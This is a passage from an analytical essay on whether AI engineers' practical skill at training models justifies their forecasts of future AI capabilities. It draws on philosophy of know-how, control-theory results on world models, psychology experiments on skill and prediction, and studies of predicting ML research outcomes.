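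Stanley and Williamson note that a fragile glass remains fragile inside hard packing material, although it would not break if struck. The comparison helps them only partly, because the packing is outside the glass, whereas the engineer's refusal comes from her own character. They could say instead that a skilled person is disposed to form the relevant knowledge *when she tries to do the thing*. That seems more plausible to me than abandoning the link between skill and knowledge, but Riley considers four replies and finds that none successfully defends a theory of this type.

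 Either way, a builder who has never seriously tried to answer a question about future systems need not be disposed to know the answer.

### What the engineer knows and what a forecaster needs

Suppose the loss on a run shoots up and an engineer, Ana, gets the run past the spike. If intellectualism is true, she knows something like this: "Going back to step 196,000 and skipping the next few hundred batches is a way for me to get this run past this spike." Writing $a$ for Ana and $r$ for the run, her know-how has the form:

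$$\exists w\; K_a(w \text{ is a way for } a \text{ to get } r \text{ past the spike})$$

A typical forecast looks quite different. One might predict, on the model of OpenAI's published expectations, that every system $s$ whose pretraining loss $L$ falls to 0.70 or below will have some transformative capability $T$:

$$\forall s\,\big(L(s) \le 0.70 \rightarrow T(s)\big)$$

The symbol $\forall s$ means "for every system $s$". Ana's claim is about one person and one run, and a single success is good evidence for it. It would remain true even if her method failed on every other run. The forecast covers systems that nobody has built, and one system with a low loss and no such capability would refute it.

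Some forecasts are existential too, such as "Some laboratory will build an AI that surpasses the best human researchers by 2028." Ana can point to the method that makes her claim true, but no one can yet point to such an AI. To support the forecast, a forecaster needs a generalization that connects existing systems with future ones, such as a trend and a reason to expect it to continue.

Ana could try to get from her own knowledge to a modest forecast as follows:

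1. Going back and skipping data got this run past its spike.
2. Future runs will resemble this one in every respect that affects whether the method works.
3. Therefore, going back and skipping data will get future runs past their spikes.

The argument needs its second premise, that conditions carry over, but Ana's know-how does not include it. To know this, she would have to know which conditions matter, and the engineers who rescued PaLM in much the same way did not know that. Even with the premise, she could conclude only that engineers will be able to rescue future runs. She would need a further truth to predict what the resulting models will be able to do.

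So intellectualism can be true while a builder's forecast is unsupported. If Ana also has experiments that support her forecast, they support it whether or not her know-how is a kind of know-that.

### Success across a range of circumstances

This result might depend on defining skill too narrowly. Katherine Hawley, whose idea Cath describes as influential, holds that a person who knows how to do something would reliably succeed at it across a range of relevant circumstances, usually normal ones. If an explosion destroyed the world's sugar, cooks would still know how to make Christmas pudding, because they would succeed if they had sugar. Noë similarly says that a pianist who loses her arms still has the ability to play but lacks a condition for exercising it, as she would if she had no piano. He adds that the claim that she still has the ability becomes less plausible as the years pass.

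With $C$ for the range of relevant circumstances, Hawley's requirement is:

$$\text{For every } c \text{ in } C, \text{ if } S \text{ tried to } F \text{ in } c, S \text{ would succeed}$$

This is a general claim, and it yields predictions. If Ana knows how to rescue runs of a certain kind, and next month's run is of that kind, she will probably be able to rescue it. Stanley has used Hawley's idea in his own theory, so an intellectualist can even say that the range is part of the truth Ana knows, namely that this is a way she could rescue runs in normal circumstances.

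These predictions are conditional, however, and hold only inside the range. Someone can have the know-how without knowing where the range ends. For instance, an engineer who was entirely reliable on Meta's smaller models could still have been surprised by the spikes in its largest.

John Bengson and Marc Moffett describe a case in which know-how does seem to extend without limit. Louis knows a procedure for finding any digit of $\pi$, although some digits are too far along for any human to reach. They offer this as a case of know-how without ability, but it also shows how a proof could justify confidence far beyond anything one has tried. Mathematicians can prove that such a procedure always gives the right digit, whereas an engineer with a recipe for training models has no such proof that it will work for larger ones.

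Hawley also denies that reliable success is sufficient for know-how. In Hawley's example, Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to. She thinks her smoking annoys him, but he minds the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette pack. She succeeds every time without knowing how to annoy him. An engineer who goes back to a checkpoint and skips some data is better off than Susie, because he performs the whole procedure on purpose. But he may be equally wrong about which part of it works, and would then be wrong about what will happen when someone changes the part he thinks is irrelevant.

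### Understanding and causes

David Löwenstein later gave a more demanding account of know-how. As *Knowledge How* summarizes it, know-how is the ability to do something intelligently, guided by an understanding of the activity. An engineer with this understanding might know what a healthy run looks like and what a rollback is meant to achieve, which would help with unfamiliar problems. How much it would help with forecasts depends on how much understanding know-how requires. If it requires knowing why the methods work, the PaLM engineers did not know how to rescue their own run, which is hard to believe. If it requires less, an engineer can have it and still not know when the methods will stop working. In both cases the engineer understands the activity of training, while a forecast about capabilities concerns the models that training produces.

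Plato and Aristotle set the most demanding standard. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that fancy cookery is a craft, because cooks know from experience what usually gives pleasure but cannot explain why. A doctor, he says, studies the nature of the patient and can give reasons for the treatment. Aristotle draws a similar line in the first book of the *Metaphysics*. Someone with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness, while someone with craft judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness, and knows why. *Knowledge How* notes that scholars still disagree about how the two philosophers related craft to experience and to scientific knowledge, but this contrast is clear enough to apply.

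By this standard, the PaLM engineers had experience of loss spikes but not a craft of curing them. The engineers who traced two of Mellum2's spikes to abnormal passages of text came closer to craft, because they had found a cause. They could predict that similar passages might disturb another run, even one unlike any they had seen, if the same cause was at work. Skill in this strong sense includes general truths that support forecasts, but someone who knows what causes spikes may know nothing about what makes a model good at mathematics.

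The truths need not be as secure as scientific knowledge in Aristotle's strict sense, which is knowledge of what could not be otherwise. An older version of *Knowledge How* gives the example of our knowledge that penicillin cures bacterial infections. This knowledge is clearly relevant to a doctor's skill, but it does not obviously count as either a skill or scientific knowledge in that sense. Similarly, engineers rely on the rule that relates the best learning rate to a model's size, but knowing the rule is not itself a skill.

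This standard is hard to use when choosing whom to believe, because Aristotle also says that in practice people with experience do no worse than people with craft, and do better than people who have theory without experience. If so, a long record of successful training runs cannot show which kind of knowledge an engineer has. Aristotle thought the ability to teach was a better sign. Someone who wants to rely on a builder's forecast should therefore ask what would cause the predicted result, and can then test that explanation on cases the builder has not yet seen.

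## Formal results on when successful control requires a predictive model

Mathematicians have asked whether anything can control a system successfully without containing a model of it, a question about machines that resembles the one philosophers ask about people's know-how. If nothing can, an engineer with a long record of success must have absorbed information about how training works, even if the engineer can't put it into words. Several theorems support a qualified version of this idea.

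### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state $s$ varies at random and a regulator that responds with an action $r$. The state and the action together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is successful if it keeps the outcome as constant as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

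$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. With two outcomes it is 1 bit if they are equally common, and about 0.47 bits if one of them occurs nine times out of ten.

Suppose an optimal regulator in a certain state sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall. But an optimal regulator has already minimized the entropy, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Varying them serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, $r = h(s)$, and Conant and Ashby call $h$ a model.

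Conant and Ashby's theorem counts a regulator as a model if its action is a function of the system's state, which is much less than most people mean by a model. A regulator that takes the same action in every state qualifies, because a constant is also a function. So does a device that merely copies its input. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex.

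A low-entropy outcome also isn't necessarily desirable. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a regulator that could clean a city's streets, but not reliably. It can make the outcome perfectly constant by doing nothing and leaving the streets full of garbage. Another commenter replies that a "good" regulator here is just one that keeps things regular. Wentworth shows how to define the outcome so that minimizing entropy amounts to maximizing utility, but grants that the original proof doesn't work with that definition.

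The 1970 paper also distinguishes regulation by error from regulation by cause. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its muscles produce more heat, which is regulation by error. The cow's skin also senses cold air, so the cow can respond before its blood cools, which is regulation by cause. Engineers who roll back a training run after a spike are regulating by error, so they need to recognize a spike but not foresee it.

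### When a regulator must keep a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a delay. The regulator first receives observations $X$ and stores a summary of them, $M$. It learns which task to perform only afterward, from a second message. Suppose it performs every task optimally and stores as little as possible. Suppose also that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of observations imply different probabilities for the system's state $S$, at least one task requires different behavior. Then $M$ must contain exactly the information in $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the possible states given the observations.

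Suppose a night-shift engineer has to leave a short note about a training run. If the morning shift will only ask whether to restart it, "yes" or "no" is enough. If they might ask anything that depends on the run's condition, the note has to preserve everything the engineer has learned about that condition.

This explains why success at tasks that call for different actions is better evidence of a model than success at many tasks that call for the same one. Someone who succeeds at a thousand tasks with the same solution may know only that solution. However, Wentworth's proof assumes perfect decisions and no wasted memory, and no engineer meets either condition.

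### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, allow for imperfect agents. They ask what an agent must have learned if it still does well after its environment changes. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, each with a finite number of possible values.
2. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision that does not affect the environment. Diagnosing an illness qualifies, but steering a car does not.
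3. No single way of deciding is best however the environment behaves.
4. Someone may change any variable, including hidden ones, by fixing its value or by altering it according to a rule that ignores the other variables. They may also choose among such changes at random. The agent learns which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions.
5. After every such change, the agent's expected utility is within $\delta$ of the best possible. This shortfall is called regret.

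For almost all such environments, an observer who knows the agent's goal can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model specifies which relevant variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. The error in each probability is at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent is imperfect, the model may omit weak causal links.

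The observer's method is to look for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether a training run will spike, and we want to know the probability $p$ of a spike at a high learning rate. We announce that with probability $q$ the run will go ahead at that rate, and that otherwise we will prevent any spike. The overall chance of a spike is $qp$, so a perfect agent switches its guess from "no spike" to "spike" when $qp$ passes one half. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then

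$$p = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.625} = 0.8$$

If the agent switches at about $q = 0.83$ for a somewhat lower learning rate, the probability of a spike at that rate is 0.6, and we have learned that the learning rate affects spikes. The agent never had to state a probability. If we allow it a regret of 0.05, it could switch at any $q$ between about 0.59 and 0.66, and our estimate of the first probability would fall between 0.76 and 0.84.

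Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. They conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model.

This conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. No engineer has shown low regret under every possible change to every variable that matters in training. The second assumption excludes much of an engineer's work, since decisions such as rolling back a run affect the run. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such decisions, but do not prove this.

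### Pursuing long sequences of goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability.

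The agent has a policy, a rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. An observer can then use the policy to estimate each transition probability. If the true value is $p$, the estimate satisfies

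$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how the observer does this, imagine a robot with a lever that opens a door 30 percent of the time. The robot must press a red or blue button and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, its goal is for the door to open *at most* $k$ times, and if it presses blue, *more than* $k$ times. The observer asks the robot to choose a button for each value of $k$, starting from zero.

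| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

Suppose the robot's failure rate is 20 percent. At $k = 2$ it must choose blue, because red's 38 percent is less than four-fifths of blue's 62 percent. At $k = 3$ it must choose red for the same reason. We see it switch at three openings out of ten, so we estimate the probability as $3/10 = 0.3$.

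The estimate happens to be exactly right, but the theorem guarantees less. The goal has a depth of 21, one subgoal for the button and two for each pull of the lever, so the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{20 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.16$$

With 200 pulls, the depth is 401 and the bound falls to about 0.04. At that depth, even a robot with a failure rate of 90 percent would have to encode the probability to within about 0.10. An agent that succeeds with any consistency at very long goals must therefore contain a fairly accurate model.

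The error bound is less informative for rare events. If the lever worked only once in a thousand pulls, the bound for the better robot at depth 401 would be about 0.0025, more than twice the true probability, so the robot could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. An engineer might similarly have a good record without knowing how often a rare failure occurs.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. A robot trying to open a door with its next action only has to pick whichever of two levers is more likely to work. It would pick the same lever whether the chances were 30 and 20 percent or 90 and 80 percent, so an observer could not recover the probabilities from its choices. An engineer may likewise know that rolling back is better than carrying on without knowing how likely either is to work. People can also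 catch a ball without predicting where it will land, so even impressive success does not always depend on prediction.

### How much the theorem establishes

I think the choice between the buttons is largely a forecasting question. To choose well, the robot must act as if it knew whether more than $k$ openings were likely, so it is no surprise that its choices reveal the probability. The theorem is still informative, because it shows that an agent cannot be good at *all* goals of a certain depth without being good at these forecasting goals. It doesn't show that an agent that has succeeded at many other goals would also succeed at these.

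Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that agents built without one acquire it.

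Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the theorem's assumptions by extending it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, the failure rate must be below one half, because the robot in the example could toss a coin to choose a button, then do its best, and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, although the coin contains no information about the door. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. With 200 pulls and a failure rate of 20 percent, the bound rises from about 0.04 to 0.05. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

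As with the good regulator theorem, people have begun to cite the result for more than it proves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that simulate environments for language-based agents, cites the 2025 proof as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. But the proof concerns environments with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and leaves open whether anything similar holds for an agent that browses the web or writes software.

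### From idealized agents to engineers

Applying these theorems to people is an analogy, because nobody can list the states of a training project or calculate how well a perfect engineer would do. The analogy still suggests what to look for in an engineer's record. Suppose one engineer has completed fifty similar runs with an inherited recipe, while another has completed ten with different model sizes, data and hardware, and had to choose different settings each time. The second engineer's record is better evidence of a general model of training, even with fewer successes, because the first may know only what to do in a familiar situation.

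Large runs depend on teams, monitoring programs and written procedures, so whatever model explains the second engineer's success might also be spread among them rather than held by the engineer. The engineer might then be unable to take it to a new job, or to use it when a journalist asks about the future.

Even a good model covers only the conditions in which the engineer has shown competence, so skill under those conditions may not enable the engineer to forecast what happens outside them. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change together, an agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing which causes the other. The K2-Horizon engineers, for example, could treat a growing gradient as a warning without knowing whether it helped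 cause the spike or was already part of it. But they would need to know which was true to predict whether a new method that limits the gradient would prevent spikes.

An agent can also have a model without being able to state it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent *knows*. An observer has to extract the model's probabilities by presenting the agent with carefully designed choices. Ryle's good cook, who has never considered a generalization about cooking, might encode many such probabilities and still answer direct questions about them poorly.

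We could try the same procedure on engineers by offering them bets on the results of future runs. Their choices would reveal the probabilities they act on, including ones they had never put into words. But the theorem guarantees accurate probabilities only for engineers who are already good at choosing between such bets. A record of successful training runs does not show that they have this skill, so we would have to test their predictions directly.

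## Psychology experiments on whether skilled people can predict

Psychologists have long tested skill and prediction separately, though in simpler tasks than training AI models. They teach people a task or recruit people already good at it, score their performance, and then score how well the same people predict or describe what happens.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the manager chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer reported how much sugar they produced. The aim was to hold output at 9,000 tons. The managers did not know that the factory followed this equation:

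$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + N_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the output on turn $t$ in thousands of tons, $P_{t-1}$ is the output on the turn before, and $W_t$ is the workforce in hundreds. $N_t$ is random noise of −1, 0 or 1, and output stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons.

Suppose the factory has just produced 5,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers. Ignoring the noise, the next output is $2 \times 8 - 5 = 11$, or 11,000 tons, which is above the target of 9,000. Employing 700 workers would have hit the target exactly, but keeping the same 700 workers after that would bring output back down to 5,000 tons, because $2 \times 7 - 9 = 5$. The right workforce is always halfway between the last output and the target, a simple rule that is hard to spot.

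Afterward the managers answered questions about the factory, such as how much it would produce next if it had just produced 6,000 tons and they now employed 900 workers. (The answer is 12,000 tons.) The answers are small forecasts, and they depend on the same equation as controlling the factory does. Practice made people significantly better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also talked through their decisions as they worked.

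In nine comparisons out of ten, better managers gave worse answers to questions about the factory, although only one of the ten results was statistically significant on its own. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because someone who soon gets output close to the target keeps seeing the same few situations, while a poor manager swings between glut and shortage and so sees more of how the factory behaves. They tested this on 38 students, who had two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who met a wider variety of situations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about situations they had met and 39 percent of those about situations they had not. The direct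 link between good control and bad answers was weak enough to be due to chance.

Success can therefore limit what a person learns. An engineer who always uses a safe learning rate will have smooth training runs but little idea of what happens at a higher rate.

Varying the target doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a second experiment, with 81 students, about half had to aim for a new target in each of three blocks. They met more situations than the students with a fixed target (39.5 on average against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24). They knew best how the factory behaved at its limits. They also had little success at their varied goals, hitting the target on only 6.3 of their last 20 turns, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems by which a model can be inferred from success at varied goals.

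### What the managers had learned

Dienes and Fahey's *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* describes their 1995 study of what people learned from practice, if not the equation. They gave trained managers hypothetical situations, such as having just employed 400 workers and produced 8,000 tons, and asked what they would do next. When the managers had handled a situation well before, they tended to repeat what had worked, but in new situations they did no better than chance. A computer model that stores successful responses and looks them up could reproduce their performance.

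In a follow-up, 20 volunteers managed the factory for 80 turns. They averaged 8.2 turns on or near the target in the first 40 and 13 in the second 40, compared with about five expected from random choices. Dienes and Fahey then showed them single output levels and asked for the right workforce for each. The volunteers answered correctly for 26 percent of the levels they had encountered before and 7 percent of the new ones. They were no more likely to be right about a level they recognized than about one they had forgotten.

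Such knowledge may be hard to use in other tasks. Dienes and Fahey cite a 1988 experiment in which Berry and Broadbent gave people two control tasks with the same equation but different cover stories. Learning one task did not help people with the other, even when the experimenters told them how the two corresponded.

These people were beginners who still missed the target two times out of three, so we should be careful about extending the results to engineers with years of practice. Even beginners sometimes learn general rules. In another of the 1995 experiments, 48 people tried to keep a computer character called Ellis polite by choosing how friendly to be. For half of them, Ellis reacted to what they had just done, and they learned a rule that they could apply in new situations. For the other half, Ellis reacted to what they had done one turn earlier, and they learned only how to respond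 in situations they had already met. The best strategy in both cases was always to be friendly, but the first group could more easily see the effects of their actions. By analogy, an engineer is more likely to learn a general truth about learning rates, which can ruin a run quickly, than about choices of data that affect a model's abilities months later.

People may also become able to explain a skill some time after they acquire it. In a 1989 experiment that Dienes and Fahey describe, learners stopped after every ten turns to give complete instructions for the task, and newcomers then tried to follow them. The instructions helped only if they came at least 40 turns after the learner's own performance had improved. An engineer who has just found a way to keep training runs stable may likewise need much more practice before their explanation helps others.

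### Skill without memory

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called HM, lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. Many psychologists and philosophers concluded that the brain stores skills separately from knowledge of facts, which would support Ryle.

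Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer dispute this in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They point out that someone had to explain the task to HM every day, and that he understood and used the explanation. In their view, practice improved only his motor acuity, the precision of his movements, which is no more a form of knowledge than a weightlifter's strength.

But HM heard nothing in the third day's explanation that he hadn't heard on the first, so the explanation can't account for his improvement. Precision of movement can't explain every case of this kind either. Dienes and Fahey report that Squire and Frambach found in 1990 that patients with amnesia initially did as well as other people at control tasks like the sugar factory. Typing in a number of workers takes no special precision. An intellectualist could still say that the patients had learned facts about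 the factory that they couldn't recall on request. HM's case therefore doesn't settle whether skill is knowledge of facts, but it shows that people can improve without remembering their attempts. A forecaster would need some record of those attempts to estimate how often a method works.

### Catching a ball

Stanley and Williamson write that an outfielder knows, through his skill at fielding, where a fly ball will land. A good outfielder usually reaches the ball in time, but in 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a way to do this without knowing where it will land.

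Imagine a ball flying, without air resistance, toward a fielder who is standing exactly where it will come down. It moves horizontally at a constant speed $v$ and stays in the air for a time $T$. After a time $t$, its horizontal distance from the fielder is

$$x = v(T-t)$$

If we measure height from the fielder's eye level, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t\,(T-t)$$

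which is zero at launch and again at landing. Let $\alpha$ be the angle above the horizontal at which the fielder sees the ball. Its tangent is the height divided by the distance:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t\,(T-t)}{v(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t$$

The factor $T-t$ cancels, so the tangent rises at the constant rate $g/(2v)$. For a ball with a horizontal speed of 17 meters per second, the tangent rises by about 0.29 every second.

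If the ball will land in front of the fielder, the tangent rises more and more slowly and then falls. If the ball will go over the fielder's head, the tangent rises faster and faster. A fielder can therefore tell which way to run without knowing how far.

A fielder who runs forward at a steady speed $w$ and arrives together with the ball also sees the tangent rise at a constant rate, $g/(2(v+w))$. Chapman suggested that fielders reach the ball by running at whatever speed keeps the rate constant, so they never have to work out $v$, $T$ or the landing point.

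Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) explains why the method still works. The tangent falls to zero if the ball drops to eye level in front of the fielder, and it grows without limit if the ball passes overhead. Neither can happen while the fielder keeps the tangent rising at a constant rate, so the fielder and the ball must meet. The fielder usually has to change speed along the way, which Chapman did not allow for.

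McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional cricketer and a professional soccer player, as each ran for about 50 balls from a machine 45 meters away. Their running speeds followed no common pattern, but the tangent of the angle at which they looked up at the ball rose at a nearly constant rate. Unless they had only a step or two to go, they were still moving when they caught the ball. When the machine fired the ball higher, so that it took about four seconds to arrive instead of three, the fielder ran more slowly and again arrived just in time. If he had known where the ball would land, it would have been safer to go there and wait. But McLeod and Dienes did not ask the fielders where the ball would land, and they accept that the fielders might have known this without using it.

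Fink, Foo and Warren later tested Chapman's theory against two rivals, one of which was that players calculate the ball's path in advance (Brown University, 2010). They had varsity players catch virtual balls whose paths changed in midair. The players moved as Chapman's theory predicted.

Stanley and Williamson could give up this example and keep their theory. They could say that at each moment the fielder knows a fact, namely that he should run *this* fast. But he could know this without knowing where the ball would land.

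### What catchers believe about catching

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they catch. Only one mentioned the changing angle of his gaze, and he was a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot. Some of the others credited only experience. The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, but a fielder facing the ball cannot detect that point and starts running before the ball reaches it.

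Next, 24 students described how their gaze would move as they watched five kinds of throw. Their accuracy reached 98 percent for one kind but was only 28 percent for a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for catching. The gaze rises all the way to such a catch, but most students thought it would rise and then fall, as the ball does. Anyone who ran in a way that made their gaze rise and fall would miss the ball. The students were as confident about this throw as about the others.

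In the last experiment, nine people caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and immediately afterward chose which of seven descriptions matched how their gaze had moved. For the catch nearest to eye level, only one person chose correctly. The participants had also answered beforehand, when they only imagined the throws. The skilled players' answers were then no more accurate than those of people who rarely played, but they were more confident, at 7.7 out of 10 against 5.4. Only two of the nine counted as skilled, so this comparison needs repeating.

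A builder may likewise have a confident but false explanation of why training runs succeed.

### When players have to predict

A fielder has several seconds to correct mistakes, but a cricket batter facing a fast bowler has almost no time. A ball bowled at 160 kilometers per hour arrives in about four-tenths of a second, and it may change direction when it bounces. Stanley and Williamson quote a 2009 review by Yarrow, Brown and Krakauer, which reports that advanced batters begin to judge the ball's path before the bowler releases it. These batters mainly use the movement of the bowler's arm and hand between the moment the front foot lands and the release. Researchers have found that this ability differs between novices and skilled players, and between skilled and elite players. They have found similar differences in tennis and squash.

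Players might learn to predict by playing, or just by watching a lot of sport. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) compared these possibilities in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*. They showed people films of free throws, stopped the films at various points, and asked whether the ball would go in. Elite players judged this earlier and more accurately than novices, and than coaches and sports journalists with comparable experience of watching basketball. Their advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they were probably reading the shooter's body movements. The researchers also stimulated people's brains and measured the response in their muscles. Only the players showed a response at a specific moment when they watched shots that were going to miss.

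This is good evidence that doing something can teach people to predict it better than watching does, and it gives some support to listening to builders rather than commentators. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to become elite players, and an unusual talent for reading movement may help players reach the top. The predictions were also firmly in-regime, since they looked only a moment ahead, at a shot the players had practiced for years. The researchers did not ask the players to predict how teams would play basketball in ten years, and the coaches and journalists might have been better at that.

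Engineers' work is sometimes like the fielder's and sometimes like the batter's. During a run, they can wait for the loss to spike and then go back to a checkpoint. Before a run that will take months, they have to choose settings that would be expensive to correct later. Someone who often chooses well probably has some ability to predict how such a run will go.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

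Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the expertise of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that what the expert can observe now is a reliable guide to what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Regular surroundings can still involve chance, as in poker, where players can develop good intuitions. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can develop them about the long-term future of politics.

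Feedback can mislead people when their predictions influence the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. A builder's forecast can also help make itself come true if it persuades a company to spend billions on the method the builder believes in.

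Both conditions hold reasonably well when an engineer tests whether a lower learning rate would reduce the loss of a small model. Each test takes a day and uses the same code, data and hardware as the one before. The result is a number, which leaves little room for argument. An engineer who wrote down a guess before each test could check about 200 guesses in a year. Chance differences between runs make the feedback less clear, but the engineer can repeat a test when the result is close.

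A forecast of what AI will be able to do in ten years meets neither condition. Someone who made one every ten years over a 40-year career would learn only four results, the last on retiring. The methods would have changed by the time each result came in, so its lesson might not apply to the next forecast. People might also disagree about whether a forecast had come true. Making a hundred ten-year forecasts at once would not provide a hundred independent tests, because a single unexpected breakthrough could falsify most of them. A forecast about the next large training run falls in between. The feedback comes within months, but an engineer may work on only a few such runs, each with something new about it.

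Kahneman and Klein add that experts often don't notice when they move from questions where their intuition is reliable to questions where it isn't, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether it is. An engineer who is right about small experiments every week could therefore feel just as sure about a forecast for the next decade. These conditions apply only to intuition, not to forecasts based on a measured trend or a tested explanation.

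## Experiments on predicting the results of machine learning research

Small machine learning experiments give quick, clear feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. If practice teaches people to predict at all, someone who has run many such experiments should be able to predict the result of the next one. Several groups have tested such predictions since 2025, though most tested predictions by AI models and only a few tested predictions by people.

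### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas that conference papers had compared, such as two methods of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. They summarized both ideas without the results and asked which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). Their human predictors were 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, who judged 45 pairs in all. About two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

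| Predictor | Accuracy | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% | 22 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 27 |
| Fine-tuned AI model that could search for papers | 64.4% | 29 |

If a predictor's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If someone guessed by tossing a coin for each of 45 pairs, their score would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. They would get between 16 and 29 pairs right about 96 percent of the time, so luck alone could produce any of the three scores.

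The sample is also too small to establish that the AI model was better than the experts. The model got seven more pairs right. If its successes were unrelated to theirs, the model alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good predictors would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

But 45 pairs are enough to rule out great skill. If the majority vote were right 75 percent of the time on questions like these, it would get 22 or fewer right in less than one in a thousand samples. The experts may be slightly better or slightly worse than chance, but their majority vote is not a reliable guide to such questions.

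Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, which makes the figure of 60 percent weaker evidence of skill. If five people guessed by tossing coins on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69 percent. The experts agreed with one another slightly more than coin tosses would, which lowers the 69 percent a little, but chance alone could still explain a score of 60 percent.

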